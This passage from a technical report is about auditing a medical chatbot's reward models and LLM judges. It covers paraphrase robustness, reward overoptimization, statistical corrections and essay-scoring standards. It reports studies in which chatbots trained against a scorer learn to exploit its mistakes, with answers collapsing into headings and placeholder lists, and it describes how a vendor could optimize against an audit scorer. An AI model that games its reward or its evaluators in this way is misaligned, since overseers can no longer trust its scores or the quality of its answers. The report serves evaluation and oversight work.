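Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench*, which keeps the RewardBench format but alters the text of its items in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing both answers or adding typing errors. They tested seven ordinary reward models and three that use a language model to pick the better answer, and both types lost accuracy. Of the seven, the model that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

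In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct answer always has its result in a box, and the wrong answer always has it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%, apparently because the reward model had been giving credit for the box.

The team then trained two reward models of its own. One learned from human ratings in the standard way, and the other also learned to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer.

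| Type of question | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Paraphrase-trained model, original text | Paraphrase-trained model, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

These averages include some deliberately hostile changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code. With paraphrasing alone, the standard model lost 5 to 7 points on most types of question, but 12 on safety. Paraphrase training made the scores more stable on every type, but the resulting model was less accurate on safety questions, whether or not the text had changed. A health service that tries paraphrase training should therefore check accuracy as well as stability.

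The auditor can test its existing scorer at lower cost by paraphrasing the replies in its validation sample, having a clinician confirm that the advice is the same, and counting how many of the scorer's marks change. The dialect tests described earlier are a version of this check.

### How selection finds the scorer's errors

The new version of the chatbot poses a different problem, because vendors often train chatbots to get higher scores from a scorer. This training reinforces any change to the replies that raises the score, including changes that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

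*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an LLM judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, so picking high-scoring replies partly selects for bias and noise. If quality and error (bias plus noise) are unrelated, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, replies that score 2 points above average will, on average, be only 1 point above average in true quality.

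Quality can fall once selecting for high scores produces replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer replies were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Overoptimization means training or selecting a system against a reward model to the point where its score keeps rising but human approval falls.

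In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training data for smaller reward models. They then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates make the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers.

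They described how the gold score changed with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here R is the average gold score, with the original chatbot's average set to 0. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones. The number α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both are fitted to data separately for each method.

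For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 100, that is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, so d, its square root, is 1.90. If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2 (invented values), the gold score would be 1.90 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 1.90), or about 0.80. Choosing from 10 answers would give 0.67, and choosing from 10,000 would give 0.65, although the reward model would rate the answers chosen from 10,000 much higher.

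Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further than best-of-n did for the same gain, but the relationship between the two reward models' scores was similar for both methods.

In one example from the study, a chatbot answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small reward model scored the answers. Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest. Out of 100, the highest-scoring answer was about a tornado. The reward model gave it 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model was evidently not a perfect substitute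 for people either.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

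$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model again stood in for people.

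A chatbot can be overoptimized even if its vendor used no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a reward model can withstand optimization. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots.

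### Training against an LLM judge

Developers now also train chatbots using scores from LLM judges that apply rubrics, including medical ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with three other LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that were not used in training.

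Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the panel on 83% of medical criteria, a rate many auditors would accept. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly begun to mark as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The agreement rate measured on the old system's replies was therefore little help in predicting how the weak judge would perform once a system had trained against it.

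The judges made ordinary mistakes. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered roughly the right topic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) found the same in mathematics, where the answers that fooled LLM judges were ordinary wrong solutions. An auditor who searches for strange or manipulative text may miss these errors.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout* when they compared the training judge with a stronger judge on difficult HealthBench questions. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and then fell to an average of 28% late in training. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

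Harsher scoring by the second judge could explain part of the gap between the two judges' scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose, since harshness alone would lower its scores throughout. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this stronger judge could still have made more mistakes as the answers changed, and no clinicians rated the answers.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. With 50% left out, the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training improved by 2 points on the medical questions and 7 on the science questions. The scores still fell from their peak, but less steeply.

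A rubric can also reward the wrong thing even when the judge applies it correctly. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten lesser qualities. A reply that omits this advice but has all ten qualities scores 10 out of 15, while a reply that includes it and has three of the others scores 8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a route to overoptimization. In an audit, the health service could fail any reply that misses the critical criterion, whatever its other marks.

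Mahmoud and colleagues found a broader version of the problem when they trained a model on medical questions with the stronger judge. LLM judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. The training judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately, but the rubrics covered too little of what makes an answer good.

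### Do several training judges help?

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with one or two LLM judges, then measured its score on HealthBench:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Average of two judges | 0.307 |
| Average, without replies on which the judges strongly disagreed | 0.347 |
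| The same filter, with more weight on the more confident judge | 0.364 |

The last row used a different pair of judges from the two rows above it. Plain averaging did worse than the best single judge, and most of the benefit came from leaving out disputed replies, which were only about 5% of the total in the first filtered run.

The evidence for the filter is weaker than the table suggests. In a smaller test, leaving out 2% of the replies gave a score of 0.273, leaving out 5% gave 0.330 and leaving out 9% gave 0.301. This uneven pattern suggests that luck in individual training runs may explain part of the gain. On a science test with five runs per method, the best combination's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini was also both a training judge and the final grader, though a grader from another company ranked the methods similarly.

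Leaving out disputed replies is more dangerous in an audit than in training. Liu and colleagues warn that one judge may have spotted a safety problem that the other missed. The health service should send the disputed replies to a clinician.

### Can another scorer provide an independent check?

Suppose 100 of the old chatbot's 1,000 replies were bad, and the scorer caught 80 of them. The vendor then trains the chatbot against the same scorer. The new version gives 80 bad replies, but the scorer catches only 20 because most are of a kind it misses. The number caught has fallen by three-quarters, while the actual number has fallen by only a fifth. If the health service assumed that the scorer still caught 80% of bad replies, it would estimate 25 bad replies when there were actually 80.

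A scorer that helped train a system is not an independent check on it. The same applies if the vendor used the scorer to choose which version to release, because picking the highest-scoring version is best-of-n selection.

A different scorer built from the same preference data may be little better. If the raters favoured confident replies, both scorers could learn to reward confidence, and the chatbot would learn to sound confident. A shared base model can also give two scorers the same leanings, as Christian and colleagues' results suggest. Vendors have a reason to choose a reward model from the same family as the chatbot, since Malik and colleagues found that training can go much worse when the two come from different families. The health service should ask the vendor which scorers, preference data and base models it used, and choose an auditing scorer that shares as few of them as possible.

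A held-out scorer, one that played no part in training, can catch errors peculiar to the training scorer, as the panels and stronger judges did in the rubric studies. But it can't catch errors that both scorers make, and Kohli found that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Reusing the training rubric also carries over its omissions, so the health service should write its own rubric or have the auditing judge compare some replies without one.

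The vendor also must not be able to optimize its system against the auditing scorer. It could do so by submitting ten versions and releasing the one with the best audit score. The health service could limit the number of attempts and keep a second scorer in reserve for the final version.

Fresh ratings from clinicians are the best check on errors that the scorers share. Clinicians have to rate the new version's replies, because ratings of the old replies can't show which of the scorers' mistakes the new version has learned to exploit. The health service should include a random sample of the new replies, since rating only those on which two scorers disagree would miss the errors both make.

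Clinicians can be misled too. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted, but their experiments could not measure this because they used a reward model in place of people. A hurried clinician might easily approve a long, tidy reply that contains one dangerous sentence. Raters therefore need enough time to check the advice itself, especially when the new version writes much longer replies than the old one.

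## How many human ratings are still needed, and can they correct the scorer?

The health service can use clinicians' ratings of a sample of replies to estimate how often the scorer wrongly passes a reply and how often it wrongly fails one. It can then use those error rates to estimate what share of all the replies clinicians would have passed.

### Working back from the scorer's pass rate

Let t be the true pass rate, the share of all replies that clinicians would pass. The scorer passes a share q₁ of the good replies (its sensitivity). It also wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, where q₀ is its specificity. Its overall pass rate is therefore

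$$p = q_1 t + (1 - q_0)(1 - t),$$

and solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have rated.

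A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would pass 60% of the replies from a chatbot whose true pass rate is 50%, and 84% from one whose true pass rate is 90%. The uncorrected figures are too high for the first chatbot and too low for the second, which shrinks the difference between them from 40 points to 24.

The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. The scorer in the first hospital example had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 25%, so its J was only 0.17. Dividing by 0.17 multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by about six, so a 2-point error becomes an error of about 12 points in the corrected rate.

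The corrected rate is also uncertain because q₁ and q₀ are themselves estimates. If the scorer marks n replies and the calibration set contains m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + t^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}.$$

Scoring more replies reduces only the first term. The other two shrink only when people rate more.

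In an example with the same judge, Lee and colleagues find that when the judge passes 30% of the replies, about 200 doubly rated cases are enough for a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. This setting is unusually favourable because the judge would pass 30% even if every reply were bad, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. By their formula, nearly all 200 cases would also have to be bad replies.

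If the judge passed 70% of the replies instead, the corrected rate would be 67%, and an interval that narrow would require about 550 doubly rated replies. The health service could get the same precision without the judge from about 340 clinician ratings of randomly chosen replies.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that division by J. It takes the scorer's average over all the replies, then adds the average difference between the human marks h and the scorer's marks s in the calibration set:

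$$\hat t = \bar s_{\text{all}} + \overline{(h - s)}_{\text{rated}}.$$

Suppose the scorer passes 760 of the 1,000 replies, and clinicians rate a random 100 of the 1,000. The clinicians pass 80 of those 100, and the scorer passes 75. The scorer's pass rate on the sample is 5 points too low, so the estimate for all 1,000 replies is 76% + 5 points, or 81%.

The same formula works for marks from 1 to 5. A reward model's scores have no fixed unit, so the auditor would have to rescale them before subtracting them from clinicians' marks. A later version called PPI++ takes care of this with a weight, λ:

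$$\hat t = \bar h_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{rated}}).$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the scorer. The auditor picks the λ that gives the most precise estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the best λ approaches zero as the scorer gets worse, so the estimate moves toward the average of the clinicians' ratings. The Rogan–Gladen formula lacks this safeguard, and a weak scorer brings its denominator close to zero.

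Researchers have tested these corrections mostly on LLM judges. The algebra is the same for reward models, but there is little direct evidence of how well the corrections work on them.

Prediction-powered inference requires the rated replies to be a random sample of the replies under audit. The auditor also can't reuse ratings that helped improve the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that adjusting the prompt after reading even a few disagreements fits the judge to those cases, which makes its errors look smaller than they are elsewhere.

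### One correction for two groups

Suppose clinicians would pass 80% of the chatbot's replies, both to patients who write in standard English and to patients who write in a dialect. The scorer's specificity is 80% for both groups, but its sensitivity is 90% for standard English and 80% for the dialect. An auditor who pools the two groups to estimate sensitivity gets 85%.

| | Standard English | Dialect | Gap |
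|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Scorer's pass rate | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity | 86% | 74% | 12 points |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The pooled correction gives 0.56/0.65 for standard English and 0.48/0.65 for the dialect, which widens the gap from 8 points to about 12. Here the gap comes entirely from the scorer having different error rates for the two, so the correction makes the error larger. Dividing by 0.65 would be right if the gap were real and the error rates were equal, because the scorer would then have shrunk the gap by exactly that factor.

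Pooled prediction-powered inference also fails, though less badly. The scorer passes 72% of the replies overall and clinicians would pass 80%, so the method adds 8 points to both groups and leaves the gap between them at 8 points.

Correcting each group separately removes the false gap on average, but the resulting estimate can be very imprecise. With 100 random clinician ratings per group and unlimited scored replies, the group-specific Rogan–Gladen correction would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points. That is worse than ignoring the scorer and using the clinicians' ratings alone, which would give a margin of 11 points. PPI++ would reduce the margin to 9 points, but the auditor still couldn't confidently rule out an 8-point gap.

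### Corrections that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler found errors of this kind when comparing two systems, which uses the same arithmetic as comparing two groups. LLM judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

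| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, where it could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Sharing one calibration set turned a real lead into a large deficit, with an interval that made the result look certain. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval still excluded the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also gave the wrong sign both without correction and with shared calibration.

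In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, and chance could explain the difference between the judge's J values (0.40 and 0.52). With shared calibration, Gemma still came out 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, along with the difference in J. A difference of zero does not justify sharing error estimates between systems. If the scorer had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for one group, and 80% for both measures in the other group, J would be 0.60 in each. But if both groups had a true rate of 80%, their observed rates would be 78% and 68%. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

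Much smaller differences in the judge's accuracy between versions can reverse a close result. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers a product change that raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%, scored by a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, it shows a gain of 1.7 points (2 × (0.90 + 0.95 − 1)). If it is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, it wrongly fails another 1.95% of them (3% of 65%), and the gain becomes a loss of 0.25 points. Scoring more outputs reduces random error but does not correct this bias.

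This is a worked example, not an experiment, but 3 points is a small difference. The reward models Mire and colleagues tested lost more accuracy than that, on average, on text translated into a dialect.

### Does the correction survive a change in the cases?

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen correction, arguing that it stays unbiased when the calibration set differs from the replies under audit, while other methods, including prediction-powered inference, can become biased. If they are right, the health service could calibrate its scorer once and reuse the result.

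The claim is correct for one kind of change, where the share of good replies shifts but the scorer's error rates don't. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's replies were good in spring, when the scorer had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. By autumn only 60% are good, and the scorer, with the same error rates, passes 59% of replies. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the spring error rates gives exactly 60%. Prediction-powered inference with the spring ratings would add 8 points to that 59% and give 67%.

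But the result holds only if the scorer's marks depend on whether a reply is good or bad, and not on who wrote the message, which system replied or how subtle the fault is. If sensitivity has fallen to 75% by autumn because the new patients write differently, the scorer passes 53% and the formula gives 51%, which is 9 points too low. Fiedler accepts Lee and colleagues' mathematics but disagrees with them about how safely an auditor can make this assumption, which failed badly in the biology results.

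This assumption seems poor for most audits, because scorers' errors vary with language, length and the system that wrote the text. Training a chatbot against a scorer can also change the scorer's errors. In the earlier example of a retrained chatbot, the scorer's specificity fell from 80% to 25%.

Prediction-powered inference also needs an assumption, but the auditor can make it true by drawing a fresh random sample from the replies under audit, separately for each group. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires fewer new ratings only if the auditor can reuse old ones. As Fiedler notes, checking whether reuse is safe requires new ratings for each system, which reduces the saving.

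### How many ratings does a scorer save?

Arawjo expresses a scorer's value as the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without it. If people rate m replies out of N, and the correlation between their marks and the scorer's is ρ, PPI++ makes those ratings worth about

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)}.$$

When the clinicians and the scorer pass the same share of replies, ρ equals kappa. If clinicians rate 100 of 1,000 replies, the scorer in the first hospital example, whose kappa was only 0.17, would make those ratings as informative as about 103 ratings without a scorer. A scorer with a kappa of 0.70 would make them as informative as about 179.

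Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. At that level, each human rating is worth roughly one and a half ratings without the judge. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.4, the judge isn't worth using. The LLM judges in the Rwandan study had an average kappa of 0.22 with a doctor, which would put them well below both thresholds.

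Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition that an audit compares, and the accompanying software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. Thirty is a minimum for the statistics to be reliable, but it may still be too few for a useful answer. If the true pass rate is 80%, 30 ratings alone leave a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 would reduce it to about 11.

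Scores need correcting even when the scorer agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference and counted how often a test on uncorrected scores reported one, which should happen 5% of the time. For ratings on a scale, false positives were most common when weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90. For pass-or-fail marks, a higher kappa lowered the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% in one scenario with a kappa of 0.81. This is probably because when a scorer has little random error, the test can mistake even a small bias for a real difference.

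Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction can reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half. As a rough illustration, suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its replies wrong and the judge also errs on 10% of them. The judge is most useful if it catches every bad reply, so that all its errors are false alarms. Even then ρ² is only 0.44, so 100 human ratings with the correction are at most as informative as 180 without it. The limit matters most for the newest systems, since an auditor may not have a judge more accurate than the system being audited.

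Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much model judges reduce the number of human labels needed. Eight models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings of a judge and a system. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, only 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human labels than checking a random sample, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

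Using a judge saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Checking a random sample without the judge would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as not using a judge. These figures assume unlimited free judging and the ideal mix of right and wrong answers in the calibration set, so real savings would be smaller. PPI++ would probably do better because it can give a weak judge less weight.

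A cheaper option is to use automated scores only to group answers before sampling them for human rating. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then drew a random sample from each confidence band in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample. Taking equal numbers from every band gave a much larger error of 4.6 points because it used too many labels on small bands. The method doesn't require the confidence scores to be accurate.

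Proving that failures are rare is particularly hard with an imperfect scorer. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the scorer flags 80% of bad replies and 10% of good ones. A chatbot exactly at the limit would have 13.5% of its replies flagged. The test sets its passing threshold below that to allow for uncertainty about the scorer's error rates. With 10,000 scored replies and a calibration set of 190 good and 10 bad ones, the threshold would be about 9.9%. The scorer flags 10% of replies even when all of them are good, so a flawless chatbot would fail the test about half the time. If clinicians had instead read 200 of its replies and found no failures, they could have been confident that the failure rate was below 2%.

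Feng and colleagues found that a judge helps under some conditions, mainly when its error rates are low enough. But every practical method they tried did clearly worse than a test given the exact error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce the error that this uncertainty causes when human ratings are scarce. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but uses the human ratings to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. This adds a little bias but lowers random variation. It cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they estimated separate error rates for cases on which the judge was more or less confident. That is a worthwhile gain for the same number of ratings, but it doesn't greatly change how many the health service needs.

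### What scores alone cannot settle

If a scorer's bias may differ between systems, collecting more scores cannot replace human ratings. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no analysis of scores alone can then reliably identify the best of several systems. Say a health service's scorer passes 80% of chatbot A's replies and 75% of chatbot B's. A may be better, or the scorer may overlook more of A's faults. Both can produce the same scores, so any rule for choosing the better chatbot from the scores must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations.

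Human ratings can also mislead if the auditor collects them selectively and then treats them as typical. Suppose the scorer's output is uncertain for 200 of the 1,000 replies. Clinicians read all 200 and a random 80 of the other 800, and they fail 60 of the 200 and 4 of the 80. The plain failure rate is 64 out of 280, or 23%. But each of the 80 stands for ten replies, so the 4 failures count as 40, and the estimate should be 100 bad replies out of 1,000, or 10%.

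Ao and colleagues apply the same weighting to the differences between human and scorer marks. Their method lets the auditor concentrate human ratings on doubtful cases, as long as every reply has a known, nonzero chance of being read by a human. If clinicians never read the replies that the scorer confidently passes, no weighting can account for the faults in those replies.

Comparisons between pairs of replies have a similar limitation. LLM judges often prefer elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to add a term for elaborateness to the Bradley-Terry model and subtract its effect. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the comparisons can't determine how large that term should be. Raising the estimated quality of every elaborate answer by one point and lowering the judge's estimated bias by one point leaves every predicted comparison unchanged.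 Collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the preference came from quality and how much from bias.

In practice, the software fills the gap with the assumption that quality is unrelated to elaborateness. The correction helped when this was roughly true and did harm when better answers were more elaborate. Xu and colleagues suggest checking the assumption against at least ten answers of trusted quality, or showing the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content. The matched versions let the auditor measure the bias directly.

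### Many groups at once

An audit may have to cover dialect, age, sex, race and their combinations. Eight groups with 30 ratings each already require 240 ratings, and the smallest groups are the hardest to sample.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a technique called multicalibration to adjust an LLM judge for many groups at once. The judge estimates the probability that people will prefer one answer to another. Multicalibration finds groups for which these estimates are too high or too low on average, and adjusts the estimates until the remaining error is small in every group and at every level of confidence.

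The method can correct the scorer even for a group that nobody has named, if a numerical representation of the text captures the pattern of errors in that group. Naming the group gives a stronger guarantee, because the method no longer has to infer membership from the text. In both cases, the guarantee weakens as the group gets smaller.

On five sets of human preferences, the method reduced errors in both named and unnamed groups and made the judge more accurate. These groups were based on features of the answers, such as whether one was longer or came from the judge's own model family. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for groups of patients or job applicants. The health service should name the groups it cares about and keep a separate random sample from each to check the result.

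### Errors in the human ratings

All of these corrections assume that the human ratings are correct. Suppose that 80% of the replies are good and clinicians mark a random 5% of all replies wrongly. They will then pass 77%. A perfect scorer would appear to have a specificity of only 83%, because about a sixth of the replies that clinicians fail are actually good. The correction would change the scorer's accurate estimate of 80% to 77%, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without removing the error.

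Rating mistakes that differ between groups are worse. If clinicians wrongly fail more of the good replies to dialect speakers than to other speakers, a group-specific correction will add that gap to an unbiased scorer's results.

Label errors can distort an audit more for small groups, even when the errors are spread evenly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped labels in the test data for ordinary classifiers, not reward models or LLM judges, and measured how far the classifiers' predicted probabilities were from the labels. In one test of income prediction, flipping 10% of the labels changed that measure by at least 20%. The effect was larger for the smallest group than for the largest in every dataset.

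Having two clinicians rate each reply in the calibration set, and a third settle disagreements, would reduce careless errors but at least double the cost. It can't produce a single right answer where clinicians firmly disagree.

### Can the scorer take a rater's place?

An auditor may want to know whether a scorer could replace a human rater on a panel, rather than how to correct a pass rate. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this that needs only a modest number of human-rated examples. In trials with six LLMs on ten datasets, the LLMs could sometimes replace human raters, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than open ones. The results also varied with the prompt.

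The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is awkward for a hospital whose clinicians share the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human ratings for each, then replaces one of those ratings with the LLM's. If the mixed panels agree with one another as well as the all-human panels do, within a margin, the LLM passes. About 100 items were often enough. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, and the task had the most influence on whether they passed.

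Passing the test supports replacing one rater on a panel with the scorer, but not having the scorer mark every reply alone, as many auditors will want. When it works alone, there are no human ratings to dilute its bias. Agreement can also be high when all the scorer's errors are in the same direction, as with the strict scorer in an earlier example. And a scorer could pass overall but fail for dialect speakers, so the health service would have to run the test separately for each group.

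Human ratings are still needed after the scorer has passed. Schultzberg points out that if a team measures real outcomes only for the changes its scorer is unsure about, the scorer can become unreliable on the changes it approves without any sign in the data. The remedy is to keep checking a random share of those approvals. At the hospital, clinicians would continue to read a random sample of the replies the scorer approved.

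## What standards must a scorer meet, and how have deployed scorers fared?

A health service that knows its scorer's error rates must still decide how much error to accept. Testing organisations have had to make this decision about essay-scoring software since the late 1990s. They have published the limits they apply, and some of their failures are documented.

### The limits for essay engines

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), written at ETS, proposed guidelines for engines that work alongside human raters on high-stakes tests. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces the three most widely used limits to that framework. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that ETS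 applied these limits, along with a stricter one for groups, to e-rater before using it on the GRE.

| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a human rater (weighted kappa and correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with the agreement between two human raters | No more than 0.10 |
| Gap between the average machine mark and the average human mark | No more than 0.15 standard deviations |
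| The same gap within any group of candidates | No more than 0.10 standard deviations |

This version of weighted kappa squares each disagreement, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The 0.70 threshold was chosen because a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variation in the marks (0.7² = 0.49). The second limit excludes engines that reach 0.70 only because the essays are easy to mark. If two people agree at 0.85 and the engine agrees with a person at 0.72, the engine meets the first limit but not the second.

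Passing the second test means little without passing the first. In the Rwandan study, the LLM judges' average kappa with a doctor was 0.10 below the kappa between two doctors. That gap is just within the limit, but only because the doctors agreed so little with each other.

The limits are conventions, and they allow errors that would matter in an audit. Suppose two groups' marks follow the same bell curve, with the pass mark at the average. If a scorer marks one group 0.10 standard deviations too high and the other 0.10 too low, it passes 54% of the first group and 46% of the second, when it should pass 50% of each. The audit would report an eight-point gap that doesn't exist, even though both errors are within the limit.

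Casabianca and colleagues explore an alternative measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). If M is the machine's mark and T is the average mark an essay would get from a very large number of raters, then

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E[(M-T)^2]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an engine that does no better than giving every essay the average mark. Unlike kappa, it doesn't fall just because individual raters are inconsistent. But estimating it requires at least two human marks on some essays, and there is no agreed pass mark.

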